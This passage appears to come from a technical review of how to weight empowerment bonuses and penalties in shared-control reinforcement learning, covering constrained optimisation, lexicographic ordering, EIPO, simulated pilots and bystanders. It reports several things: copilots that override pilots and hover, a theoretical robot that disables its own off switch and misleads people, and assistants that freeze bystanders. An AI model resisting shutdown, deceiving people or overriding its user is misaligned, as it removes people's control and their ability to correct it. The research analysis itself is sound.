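maximise T(π) subject to X(π) ≥ d

Here π is the policy and d is the floor. The standard way to solve such a problem introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is zero or positive:

L(π, λ) = T(π) + λ × (X(π) − d)

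For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that AvE's formula would select with a weight of λ. The difference is that training adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (d − X))

where η is a small step size. If the player has less empowerment than the floor, the weight rises. If the player has more, it falls, and it reaches zero when the copilot respects the floor without any incentive. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the relation from the other side, treating a weighted exploration bonus as the solution to a problem that requires a certain amount of exploration. A designer who fixes c has in effect chosen a floor without knowing what it is.

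A floor on empowerment is easier to interpret than a weight because it is in units of empowerment alone. If the designer doubles the task reward, the same policies satisfy the floor and the Lagrange multiplier doubles.

Constraints can also reach compromises that no weight can. Suppose a copilot has three policies:

| Policy | Task reward | Empowerment | Score at weight c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and ignore the player | 10 | 0 | 10 |
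| Land with the player steering | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4c |
| Hover | 0 | 10 | 10c |

The shared landing beats the first policy only if c is above 1.5, and it beats hovering only if c is below about 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions. A floor of 4 excludes the first policy, and the shared landing has a higher task reward than hovering, so it is the best of the three.

That answer holds only if the copilot must pick one policy and keep to it. A copilot could instead choose at random before each flight, ignoring the player 60% of the time and hovering 40% of the time. It would average 0.6 × 10 = 6 points of task reward and 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of empowerment. That is more reward than the shared landing earns, with the same empowerment. But the craft would never land on the flights when the copilot hovers, and the player would have no influence on the rest.

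Adjusting the multiplier leads towards this mixture. At λ = 1, landing alone and hovering both score 10, while the shared landing scores 8. Below 1, the copilot lands alone, empowerment is 4 units below the floor, and the multiplier rises by 4η at each update. Above 1, the copilot hovers, empowerment is 6 units above the floor, and the multiplier falls by 6η. If the policy responds fully each time, the copilot hovers for about 40% of the updates, and average empowerment over training meets the floor exactly. The copilot saved at the end of training will either land alone or hover, depending on when training stops.

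A condition on individual flights avoids the problem. If at least 95% of flights must provide 4 units of empowerment, the shared landing passes but the random mixture fails, because only 40% of its flights provide that much. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) includes experiments with a method of this type, an algorithm by Chow and colleagues that limits the probability of a cost exceeding a set level.

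When some weight would select the compromise, setting a floor on the bonus slightly too high does less damage than setting the weight slightly too high. In the earlier example, the steadied landing had a task return of 95 and a total bonus of 300, while hovering had a task return of −100 and a total bonus of 1,000. With a floor of 310, a copilot restricted to that example's three policies would hover on one flight in 70 and make the steadied landing on the rest. With a weight just above the point where hovering scores higher than the steadied landing, it would hover on every flight.

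The designer still has to decide what the empowerment floor applies to. A floor on the total over a flight encourages a copilot that falls short to stay in the air longer. Averaging per step only partly fixes this, because a long hover can still offset the low empowerment of the descent. A floor at every moment would rule out landing if empowerment on the ground is below it. The designer must also choose a value for the floor, and if it is too high, no policy will satisfy it.

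### Priority orders and thresholds

A designer who does not know what level is attainable can rank the objectives instead. Skalse and colleagues train an agent to maximise one reward and then, among the policies that achieve that maximum, to maximise a second. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before it considers the next. In the version that learns action values, the agent chooses in each state as follows:

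1. Keep the actions whose value for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best.
2. Among those, keep the actions whose value for the second reward is within τ of the best that remains.
3. Choose at random from what is left.

AvE's override rule already has a similar shape, with following the player's command as the second priority.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to the right policy in a finite system if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than any gap between two action values. They acknowledge that a designer generally cannot know that gap in advance. If τ is larger, the loss on the first reward is still at most τ/(1 − γ), but with τ = 1 and γ = 0.99 that bound is 100 points, as much as the reward for landing, because the agent can lose a point at every step.

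With no tolerance, the second objective matters only in exact ties. If the task comes first and there is no discounting, every safe landing is worth the same 100 points, so the copilot chooses the one with the most empowerment and touches down at the last moment. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the discounted reward, so the ties disappear and empowerment has almost no effect. If empowerment comes first, the copilot hovers. In the three-policy example, neither order selects the shared landing.

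Suppose empowerment comes first but counts only up to a threshold of 4 units. The shared landing and hovering then tie on empowerment, and the task reward decides in favour of the shared landing. Training with such a threshold is difficult. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. This fails when the threshold applies to a running total, because the right action also depends on how much empowerment the copilot has already accumulated. A player with 3 units so far needs 1 more, but one with none needs 4, even if their craft are in the same place. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees and could fail to reach the goal. They propose an algorithm that improves the policy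 directly instead.

Skalse and colleagues report a case that looks like stalling. They ranked safety above performance in a large grid where an agent had to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares, and each step had a one-in-ten chance of moving the agent in a random direction. The agent trained with action values was the safest of all the agents tested, but it earned no reward. This is probably because every route to the goal carried some risk, and under a strict ranking no amount of reward can justify even a small risk. Two agents trained with a policy-based version of the same ranking earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the others, so the outcome depended on the learning algorithm as well as the ranking.

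In a simulated road junction, by contrast, no algorithm reduced collisions below the level of a random agent. The agents still improved on their second objective and reached the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. A copilot that ranked the player's control first would likewise pursue the task when it could not learn to preserve control, and a designer who looked only at the landings might not notice the failure.

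### Weights that change during training

The policy-based method of Skalse and colleagues ranks objectives indirectly, through a weighted sum whose weights it recalculates from the multipliers at each update. Other researchers have used changing weights to solve the more general problem of a bonus that helps early in training but interferes later.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, studied bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states. Such a bonus helps an agent find rewards that are hard to reach, but it can distract the agent when rewards are easy to find. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), puts the condition on the task reward:

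maximise T(π) + X(π) subject to T(π) = max over π′ of T(π′)

X is now the expected total of the exploration bonus. The agent may pursue this bonus only as long as it earns as much task reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus. With a multiplier λ, the reward at each step becomes (1 + λ) × task reward + bonus, so the bonus has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) relative to task reward. This weight is 1 at λ = 0 and 0.2 at λ = 4.

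Nobody knows the best attainable task return in advance, so EIPO estimates it by training two policies at once. One pursues the task reward and the other pursues the mixture. The algorithm alternates between them, and after each round of training the mixed policy it updates the multiplier:

λ ← λ − β × (T_mixed − T_task)

where β is a step size. When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the other, λ rises and the bonus loses influence. To avoid running both policies all the time, EIPO estimates the difference from the experience of one of them, on the assumption that they behave similarly.

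Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small maze. The goal was at the top, and randomly placed dots kept the corridor at the bottom looking new. An agent with a fixed bonus spent its time in the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did slightly better than both. Its multiplier fell for about the first half-million steps, while the agent explored, and rose after about a million steps, once the agent had found the goal.

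Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games by estimating the probability that one method outscores another. The fixed bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring an agent trained on the game score alone, which is no better than chance. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the same agent (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), and a 0.59 probability of outscoring a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. EIPO's multiplier rose during training in most games, as such a schedule assumes, but it fell in a few. In one of these, *Carnival*, the score jumped near the end as the agent began exploring more. On a smaller set of games, they tried several fixed weights for each game, and EIPO still outperformed the fixed bonus.

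The advantage was less clear in games that require a lot of exploration, where EIPO averaged 436 and an improved fixed bonus averaged 427, with confidence intervals from about 100 to more than 850. When Chen and colleagues switched to a different exploration bonus and kept the same settings, the gains became less consistent, so EIPO may itself need some tuning. They suggest that the method could balance other auxiliary terms, but none of their experiments involved empowerment or a human user.

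The main objection to EIPO in shared control is that it lets the copilot pursue the bonus only when doing so does not reduce task performance, which is the same as ranking the task first. That condition is appropriate when the bonus is an aid to learning, but it does not benefit a player who would accept a slightly worse landing in return for more control. A designer could instead put the condition on empowerment, but that again requires choosing a floor.

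A designer can also fade the bonus out altogether. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues that a bonus should shrink to zero by itself once the agent understands its surroundings. Bonuses for learning something new can do this, but an empowerment bonus does not, because a controllable state remains controllable however well the copilot knows it. The designer therefore has to impose a schedule, and once the weight reaches zero, further training can remove whatever protection the bonus provided.

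In practice, a weight is also hard to change partway through training. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that an agent which learns a single value for the weighted total keeps its old bonuses in that estimate, and a new weight affects only later rewards. Learning a separate value for each of the two objectives allows the balance to be changed without waiting for the old bonuses to fade from the estimate.

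Changing the weight within a flight is riskier. A designer might want a weight of 1 high above the ground and 0.1 near it, where the player needs to descend. Suppose empowerment is 10 high up and 2 near the ground, and the copilot earns the change in empowerment times the weight at the state it has just reached. Without discounting, climbing earns 1 × 8 = 8 points and descending loses 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the copilot gains 7.2 points each time it climbs and descends. Defining the potential as weight times empowerment fixes this. The potential is then 10 high up and 0.2 near the ground, so climbing earns 9.8 points and descending loses the same amount.

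*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that guarantees for changing potentials require this kind of structure and do not extend to arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. It also considers giving a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone. A copilot could not accumulate this bonus by hovering, but the bonus could still change which route the copilot preferred.

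### Non-linear combinations and an objective without a task

If empowerment is part of the aim, a designer may want to reward balance between the objectives, and a simple way to do this is to multiply them. In the three-policy example, the shared landing scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the two extremes score 0. The designer has to multiply within each flight before averaging across flights. The random mixture of the two extremes would score 0 on every flight, but multiplying its averages would give 6 × 4 = 24 and wrongly rank it above the shared landing.

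Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and drop the task reward. Their robot's only objective is the power of the people around it, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They list properties that a measure of power should have and prove that these determine the form of most of the equations. The first gives the capability C of person h to reach goal g from state s:

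C_h(g, s) = 1 if s already satisfies g
C_h(g, s) = 0 if the process has ended without g
C_h(g, s) = γ_h × the expected C_h(g, s′) otherwise

This is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay by γ_h. It depends on a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including the mistakes they would make. The person's individual power, in bits, combines all the goals:

I_h(s) = log2 Σ_g C_h(g, s)^ζ

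The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can reach any of four goals with certainty has log2 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum with ζ = 2 is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the person has 0 bits, so the measure favours reliable control. Because it counts successes, it also detects the swapped goals in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' rewired interface, where the person's capability for both goals drops to zero.

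The next equation combines the people present:

P(s) = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ × I_h(s))

A larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has the least power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, then P = −log2(0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If one of them drops to 1 bit, P is −log2(0.5 + something positive), which stays below 1 however much the other gains. Under an equally weighted sum, a gain of more than 1 bit for the other person would outweigh the loss.

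The protection weakens as more people benefit. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people, each starting with 1 bit, cannot make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one other person when ξ = 1 and three when ξ = 2. With ξ = 1, the robot would accept the loss if two others each rose from 1 bit to more than 2. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

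A last equation combines power over time and across uncertain futures:

L(s) = −log2 E[(Σ_k γ_r^k × 2^(−η × P(s_k)))^ρ]

Here s_k is the state k steps later, γ_r is the robot's discount factor, and η and ρ are positive numbers that penalise unevenness over time and uncertainty. The robot favours actions that lead to a higher L but does not always choose the one with the highest. With one person, one future moment and all three exponents set to 1, an even chance of 0 or 4 bits is worth about 0.9 bits instead of the average of 2. A copilot with this objective would therefore prefer steady, moderate control to a gamble between extremes.

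Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in several simple situations. It may ask the person to confirm a command it cannot undo. If people give a wrong command 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99, it asks once. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could never reach the goal. A copilot that blocked every descent would likewise lower the person's power, if its model included landing as a goal.

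The same reasoning can lead the robot to disable its own off switch. Because the robot helps people achieve their goals, losing it permanently would reduce their power. In one calculation, a person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves a pause button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven, but it disables a button that would destroy it unless the chance of anyone pressing that button is very small. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help them coordinate. They report no experiments and call for independent attempts to find failures.

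Dropping the task reward also makes it more important where the model ends. With one person and all the exponents set to 1, each step adds 2^(−I) to the sum inside L, which the robot tries to keep small. Suppose γ_r is 0.99 and hovering leaves a player with 2 bits. Each step then adds 0.25, for a total of about 25 over a long flight. If a crash leaves the player with 0 bits and the model ends there, the crash adds only 1, so crashing scores better than flying. The objective discourages crashing only if the model continues afterwards, because the player's lack of power then adds 1 at every step, for a total of about 100.

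Heitzig and Potham also describe a way to reintroduce a task. The robot could assist its user in the ordinary way but take only actions after which the expected long-term cost is no higher than if everyone's combined power stayed at its present level. The minimum empowerment would then depend on the situation, so the designer would not have to choose a figure. In the lander example, the limit would be 25. It would forbid the crash if the model continued past that point, but it would also forbid a safe landing if the model included nothing for the player to do on the ground.

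## Simulated users and the empowerment weight

Simulated users let researchers train and test assistants over thousands of episodes, including at weights that would frustrate or endanger a person. Du and colleagues used them on the grid of heavy blocks, where empowerment was the assistant's only objective, and in Lunar Lander, where they varied the weight on the empowerment term.

### Freeing a trapped person on a grid

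The simulated person on the grid always tried to move closer to a goal that the assistant could not see. The assistant could shift any block into an adjacent open cell. In some trials two blocks shut the person into a corner, and in others four blocks surrounded them at the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each assistant and starting position. A trial failed if the person did not reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

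They compared empowerment with goal inference, giving the inferring assistant a list of either two candidate goals or every cell on the grid. They also tested an assistant that knew the goal. The table shows success rates, with the mean number of steps in brackets:

| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
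| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Empowerment proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Assistant that knew the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Empowerment was as reliable as goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals, but slower. Starting from the centre, the person needed an average of 4.8 steps with empowerment and 2.57 with goal inference. The empowerment assistant has no information about the goal, so it does not prioritise clearing the side that faces the goal.

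The step counts exclude failed trials, which makes the unreliable assistants look faster than they are. Goal inference over every cell averaged 2.27 steps from the centre, counting only the half of trials in which it succeeded. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, its average would be about 501.

In most of those failures, the person was waiting beside a blocked goal. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would have moved the block away. They suggest combining the two methods, so that the assistant infers the goal when it can and uses empowerment otherwise.

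Du and colleagues added the proxy results after reviewers asked how the proxy compared with true empowerment. One failure in 100 trials is too little to show a difference in reliability, but the proxy took about 68% more steps from the corner and 40% more from the centre. The assistant blocked the goal in the failed trial, as it did in the failures of goal inference.

Another reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper objected that both test environments suit empowerment, because in each one reaching more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. The reviewer asked for a test with hazards or obstacles. A hazard with unpredictable effects would also have tested the proxy's main weakness, which is that it counts noise as control.

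### Simulated pilots in Lunar Lander

For Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues used simulated pilots designed by Reddy and colleagues. They trained one pilot that could see the landing site, then impaired it in four ways:

- The Noop pilot gives no commands.
- The Laggy pilot repeats its previous command 85% of the time.
- The Noisy pilot gives a wrong command 30% of the time, such as down instead of up.
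- The Sensor pilot steers left or right towards the site but never fires the main thruster.

Du and colleagues trained copilots with each of these pilots for 500 episodes, with and without the empowerment bonus. For the bonus, they tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. They then paired each copilot with each pilot and counted successful landings in 100 episodes, averaging over 10 random seeds. These are the landing rates with the best copilot of each kind:

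| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The unimpaired pilot landed 58.2% of the time on its own, so none of the assisted pilots came close to it.

The bonus made the largest difference to the Noisy pilot. The copilot was slightly worse than no copilot until the bonus was added, and then the pilot landed more than two and a half times as often as it did alone. The Laggy pilot's landing rate fell by 1.1 percentage points with the bonus, but this is not a clear difference, because each landing rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points even if all 1,000 evaluation flights were independent.

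The Noop pilot never gives a command, so its effective empowerment is zero and it gives the copilot no clue about the landing site. The bonus still raised its landing rate from 5.9% to 9.7%. Any real improvement must come from the copilot's own flying, because the pilot had no control to preserve. A higher landing rate is therefore not evidence that the bonus gives the pilot more influence.

The comparison is also somewhat biased towards the bonus. Du and colleagues chose the bonus's weight by comparing several values, while the copilot without it had its weight fixed at zero. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it really is. This could explain part of the small gain with the Noop pilot, but it is less likely to explain the 22-point gain with the Noisy pilot.

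### What happened at high weights

The largest weight in the sweep was a million times the smallest, but the paper reports landing rates only for the best weight. If each weight was ten times the one before, the true best value could be anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01.

Du and colleagues report qualitatively that raising c_emp generally shifts the copilot's behaviour towards stabilising the craft. When c_emp is too high, the copilot tends to override the pilot and only hover. They warn that a copilot that mainly optimises empowerment can prevent landing altogether.

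In the earlier worked example, without discounting, hovering beat landing once the weighted bonus from 800 extra steps exceeded 200 points. That would take an average variance above 250 per step at a weight of 0.001, but only above 0.025 at a weight of 10. The top of the sweep's range could therefore favour hovering even if the unweighted bonus were tiny.

The description is consistent with the theory of hovering, but it does not show whether the landing rate drops suddenly, or whether the copilot starts to hover before it starts to block landings as the weight increases. Checking this would require the landing rate, the time in the air and the share of commands overridden at each weight. Those figures would also show a designer how much room for error there is, since a copilot that works at a weight of 0.001 might fail at 0.002 or not until 1.

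Before publication, one reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper predicted that the bonus would encourage the copilot to prevent landings. The same reviewer asked why the reward included landing at all if the method was supposed to work without knowing the goal. The hovering at high weights suggests that the reward included landing because empowerment gives the copilot no reason to bring the craft down. Another reviewer asked for a more thorough study of c_emp, saying it seemed critical for adding the new term without harming the person's performance. The published paper describes the hovering but does not include that study.

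### Why empowerment alone works on the grid

On the grid, the assistant cannot replace the person's actions, so it can raise their empowerment only by changing what is around them. Suppose empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the person could occupy after one step, including their current one. With a block on every side, there is one such cell, so empowerment is 0 bits. Removing one block raises it to 1 bit, and removing all four raises it to log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. If the assistant then puts one block back, empowerment falls to 2 bits. Obstructing the person lowers the assistant's reward, and once the way is clear, the person walks to the goal without needing the assistant's approval.

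In Lunar Lander, by contrast, the copilot can refuse the command to land without losing any bonus. To obey it, the copilot has to give up a state that earns it reward, while the grid assistant only has to keep out of the way.

A shared workspace can therefore tolerate a heavy weight on empowerment. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to cross a space shared with five simulated pedestrians. Its reward was:

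R = (1 − β) × E_human + β × R_task

Setting β to 0.25 gave empowerment three times the weight of the task reward, equivalent to c = 3 in AvE's formula. The robot still reached its own goal within 20 seconds in 99% of 500 test runs. It took 10.9 seconds on average, compared with 10.6 for the strongest robot trained without the empowerment term. The pedestrians took 9.1 seconds instead of 10.7, as fast as when the robot was invisible to them.

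The two parts of this reward conflict much less than they do in Lunar Lander. A robot that reaches its destination does not take away the pedestrians' options, and it may even clear their path. The figure of 3 is hard to compare with AvE's 0.001 because the two studies measure empowerment and task reward in different units. Van der Heiden and colleagues also started training with examples from an existing navigation method, so the robot already had records of successful trips. The update rule printed in their paper adds the two rewards without β, which leaves some doubt about the ratio used in training.

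Goals that require giving up options remain a problem even in a shared workspace. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would have a reason to discourage them from having a child.

### Larger tasks and later sweeps

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended empowerment to tasks too large for AvE's random rollouts. Its method trains one network to score how well a later state fits the present state and the actions of both the person and the assistant. A second network scores the same fit without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the first score minus the second, which measures the action's influence by how much it helps predict the later state. Averaged over what the person and the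 assistant actually do, this reward estimates effective empowerment.

On the original grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The paper also tested both methods in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a simulated person prepares dishes while the assistant moves ingredients around the kitchen. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate recorded play. Average rewards in three kitchens were:

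| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

A poor estimate of empowerment badly hurt AvE's result in the Cramped Room. Changing the weight would not have fixed this, because AvE was optimizing the wrong quantity.

In the Coordination Ring, the assistant that maximised effective empowerment waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling that other pot would have completed a dish sooner, but following the person made their choice matter more. The assistant had no task reward to weigh against empowerment, so the experiments do not show how much empowerment to trade for faster cooking.

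Later work has mostly applied empowerment to agents acting alone. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state. Agents trained to maximise it developed complex behaviour, such as building a house in the video game Crafter, without being told to.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) compared several weights in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, also for agents without a user. They estimated empowerment from recorded data and used it as a bonus to help simulated robots explore. When a robot arm had to move a cube, a weight of 10 worked best, while a weight of 3 was only slightly better than no bonus. When a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, weights of 3, 10 and 30 all helped.

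The best weight was 10 in six of the nine tested combinations of task and recorded data, and 30 in the other three. In three of the four tasks, the best weight changed when the robot learned from different data. Where 30 was best, a larger weight might have been better still, because 30 was the highest tested.

Garg and colleagues based the empowerment bonus on the highest empowerment reached at any point in an episode, because adding empowerment to the reward at each step can keep an agent from leaving a highly empowered state. With their bonus, a lander would gain no extra reward by hovering after it had passed through its most controllable state. The bonus would also do nothing to preserve the player's control on the way down, so it is better suited to exploration than to protecting a user. Garg and colleagues reduced its weight to zero by the middle of training, which worked better than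 keeping it constant.

### Bystanders

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses simulations to study how an assistant with one user affects other people. Each test placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid. The two simulated people followed planned routes to a series of goals. The assistant trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

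The study counted a bystander as disempowered if they had less empowerment than they would with an assistant acting at random. This baseline differs from having no assistant, since random moves can also get in the bystander's way. The paper defines empowerment using everyone's actual policies, but its estimate assumes that every action is random except the first action of the person being measured. The estimate therefore reflects the options the layout leaves open more than the influence people have while the assistant pursues its aims.

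The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

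Maximising the user's empowerment was often bad for the bystander, but goal inference was worse when the assistant could do more. The difference between the two objectives was small enough to be due to chance when the assistant could move only adjacent boxes, but very large when it could freeze the bystander for three steps. The paper suggests that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze them to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing them brought less benefit.

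The assistant could cause harm without acting against the bystander. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant had no reason to move the box blocking the way out. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weights. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering a goal. In 106 of these, maximising only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Maximising the equal-weight sum instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. In one layout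 that the paper examines closely, both people still did better than with an assistant acting at random.

These results cover only equal weights on the user's and the bystander's empowerment. With equal weights, the assistant accepts any loss to the bystander that is smaller than the user's gain. Suppose an action raises the user's empowerment from 2 bits to 3 and lowers the bystander's from 1 bit to 0.4. The total rises by 0.4 bits, so the assistant takes the action. It would refuse if a bit for the bystander counted more than 1.67 times as much as a bit for the user.

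Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power would rule it out even with no separate weight for the bystander. If ξ were 1 and the same figures measured power in their sense, the combined power would fall from about 0.42 to 0.18. The designer would still have to choose ξ.

### What simulated users cannot show

Most of these simulated users behave the same way however the assistant treats them. The simulated person on the grid waits beside a blocked goal until time runs out, whereas a real person might look for another route or tell the assistant to move. The Noisy pilot makes mistakes at the same rate whether the copilot helps or gets in the way. A human pilot might learn to fly better, rely too much on the copilot or start giving exaggerated commands to overcome it. The weight that works best with a fixed pilot may therefore be wrong for someone who adapts.

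A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper raised the related concern that an overly aggressive assistant may change how people behave, and that someone who controlled its aggressiveness could use it to manipulate them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* acknowledges that its bystanders do not adapt to repeated interference, though real people might.

Simulated pilots also have no opinion about how much control they have. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) followed its tests on simulated pilots with a study in which eight people played Lunar Lander. Flying alone, they landed at the goal in 14% of flights and crashed in 85.8%. An ordinary copilot raised the landing rate to 68.2% and cut the crash rate to 3.6%. About 28% of the assisted flights ended with neither a crash nor a landing at the goal, compared with 0.2% when people flew alone. A simulation could have produced these counts, but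 not the participants' judgment that a copilot that intervened more selectively was easier to use and better at preserving their autonomy.

Language models can play users who hold conversations and give feedback, but they have similar problems. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with real people in tests of AI agents. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions than people did, and they were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

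*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that asked two agents for YouTube channel materials, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered files and the other delivered only image prompts, but the simulated user responded to both with similar approval. If a simulated user cannot tell such different results apart, its approval is a poor guide to whether a copilot's empowerment weight leaves a person enough control.

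## Penalties for intervening, for side effects and for departing from a reference policy

Auxiliary penalties, like the empowerment bonus, can ruin the task if their weight is too large, but usually because the agent does too little.

### Penalising assistance

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* describes BRACE, a copilot that estimates the probability of each possible goal and uses the estimates to set the assistance level α. An expert policy, trained beforehand to head for the goal and avoid obstacles, supplies the machine's share of each command. In training, the copilot's reward at each step is the sum of six terms:

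| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| −10 × collision | Penalises hitting an obstacle |
| +2.5 × α × p_max × near | Rewards assistance near the predicted target |
| −1.5 × α × far | Penalises assistance far from any target |
| +3 × p_max × (d_before − d_now) | Rewards progress towards the goal |
| −1.5 × α² | Penalises assistance everywhere |
| +2 × log(p_true) | Rewards identifying the goal correctly |

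Collision, near and far each equal 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise. p_max is the probability the copilot gives its most likely goal, p_true is the probability it gives the real goal, and d is the distance left to travel. BRACE tunes the weights by random search and expects that moving to another task would mainly require resetting two of them, one for safety near obstacles and one for how readily assistance engages.

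Near the predicted target, the terms that depend directly on α add up to 2.5 × p_max × α − 1.5 × α². This sum is largest when α is about 0.83 × p_max, so a copilot that is 90% sure of the goal should take three-quarters of the control, and one that is 40% sure should take a third. Doubling the weight on α² to 3 halves both shares. Without the α² penalty, the sum is largest at α = 1, so the copilot would take full control near its predicted target even when it was very unsure of the goal.

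Squaring α makes the copilot's level of assistance change gradually with the weight w. If the penalty were w × α, the copilot would take full control near the target when w was below 2.5 × p_max and none when w was above it, a jump like the one between landing and hovering. With the square, a little assistance adds almost nothing to the penalty and each further increase adds more, so intermediate levels of assistance can also be optimal.

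The ablation of BRACE's reward removed terms one at a time and compared cumulative reward during training. Without the α² penalty, the copilot over-assisted and ended with lower performance. Removing the progress term hurt performance the most. Removing the collision term hurt early learning, but the copilot eventually recovered. Cumulative reward is an awkward measure here because, if it includes the α² term, a copilot trained without the penalty loses points for assisting heavily even if it reaches just as many targets. The ablation also tested only two weights on α², 0 and 1.5, so it does not show what a heavier penalty would do.

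Another ablation gives some idea of how much too little assistance hurts performance. When the researchers replaced the copilot's goal probabilities with a uniform distribution, the copilot assisted more cautiously. The success rate fell by 7.4%, and the average completion time rose from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds.

BRACE's reward may also encourage stalling. Beside the target, a copilot that is 90% sure of the right goal and takes three-quarters of the control earns about 0.84 points per step from the near-target and α² terms, and loses about 0.21 for its remaining doubt (assuming a natural logarithm). Staying there would therefore earn about 0.63 points per step, much as hovering earns AvE's bonus. But BRACE's copilot has little opportunity to stall, because it chooses only how much control to give the expert policy, which heads for the goal. Restricting a copilot's choices can thus give some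 protection against a badly chosen weight.

### Uncertain goals and tight spaces

BRACE's designers also prove that the best assistance level falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and rises as obstacles or other constraints become more severe. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the goal probabilities. The proof makes four assumptions:

- For each goal, the benefit of assistance is a smooth function of α that curves downwards near the best level.
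- Tighter constraints never make extra assistance less valuable.
- A single number describes how concentrated the goal probabilities are, and entropy falls as that number rises.
- Extra assistance is worth more for the true goal than it is on average across all the goals.

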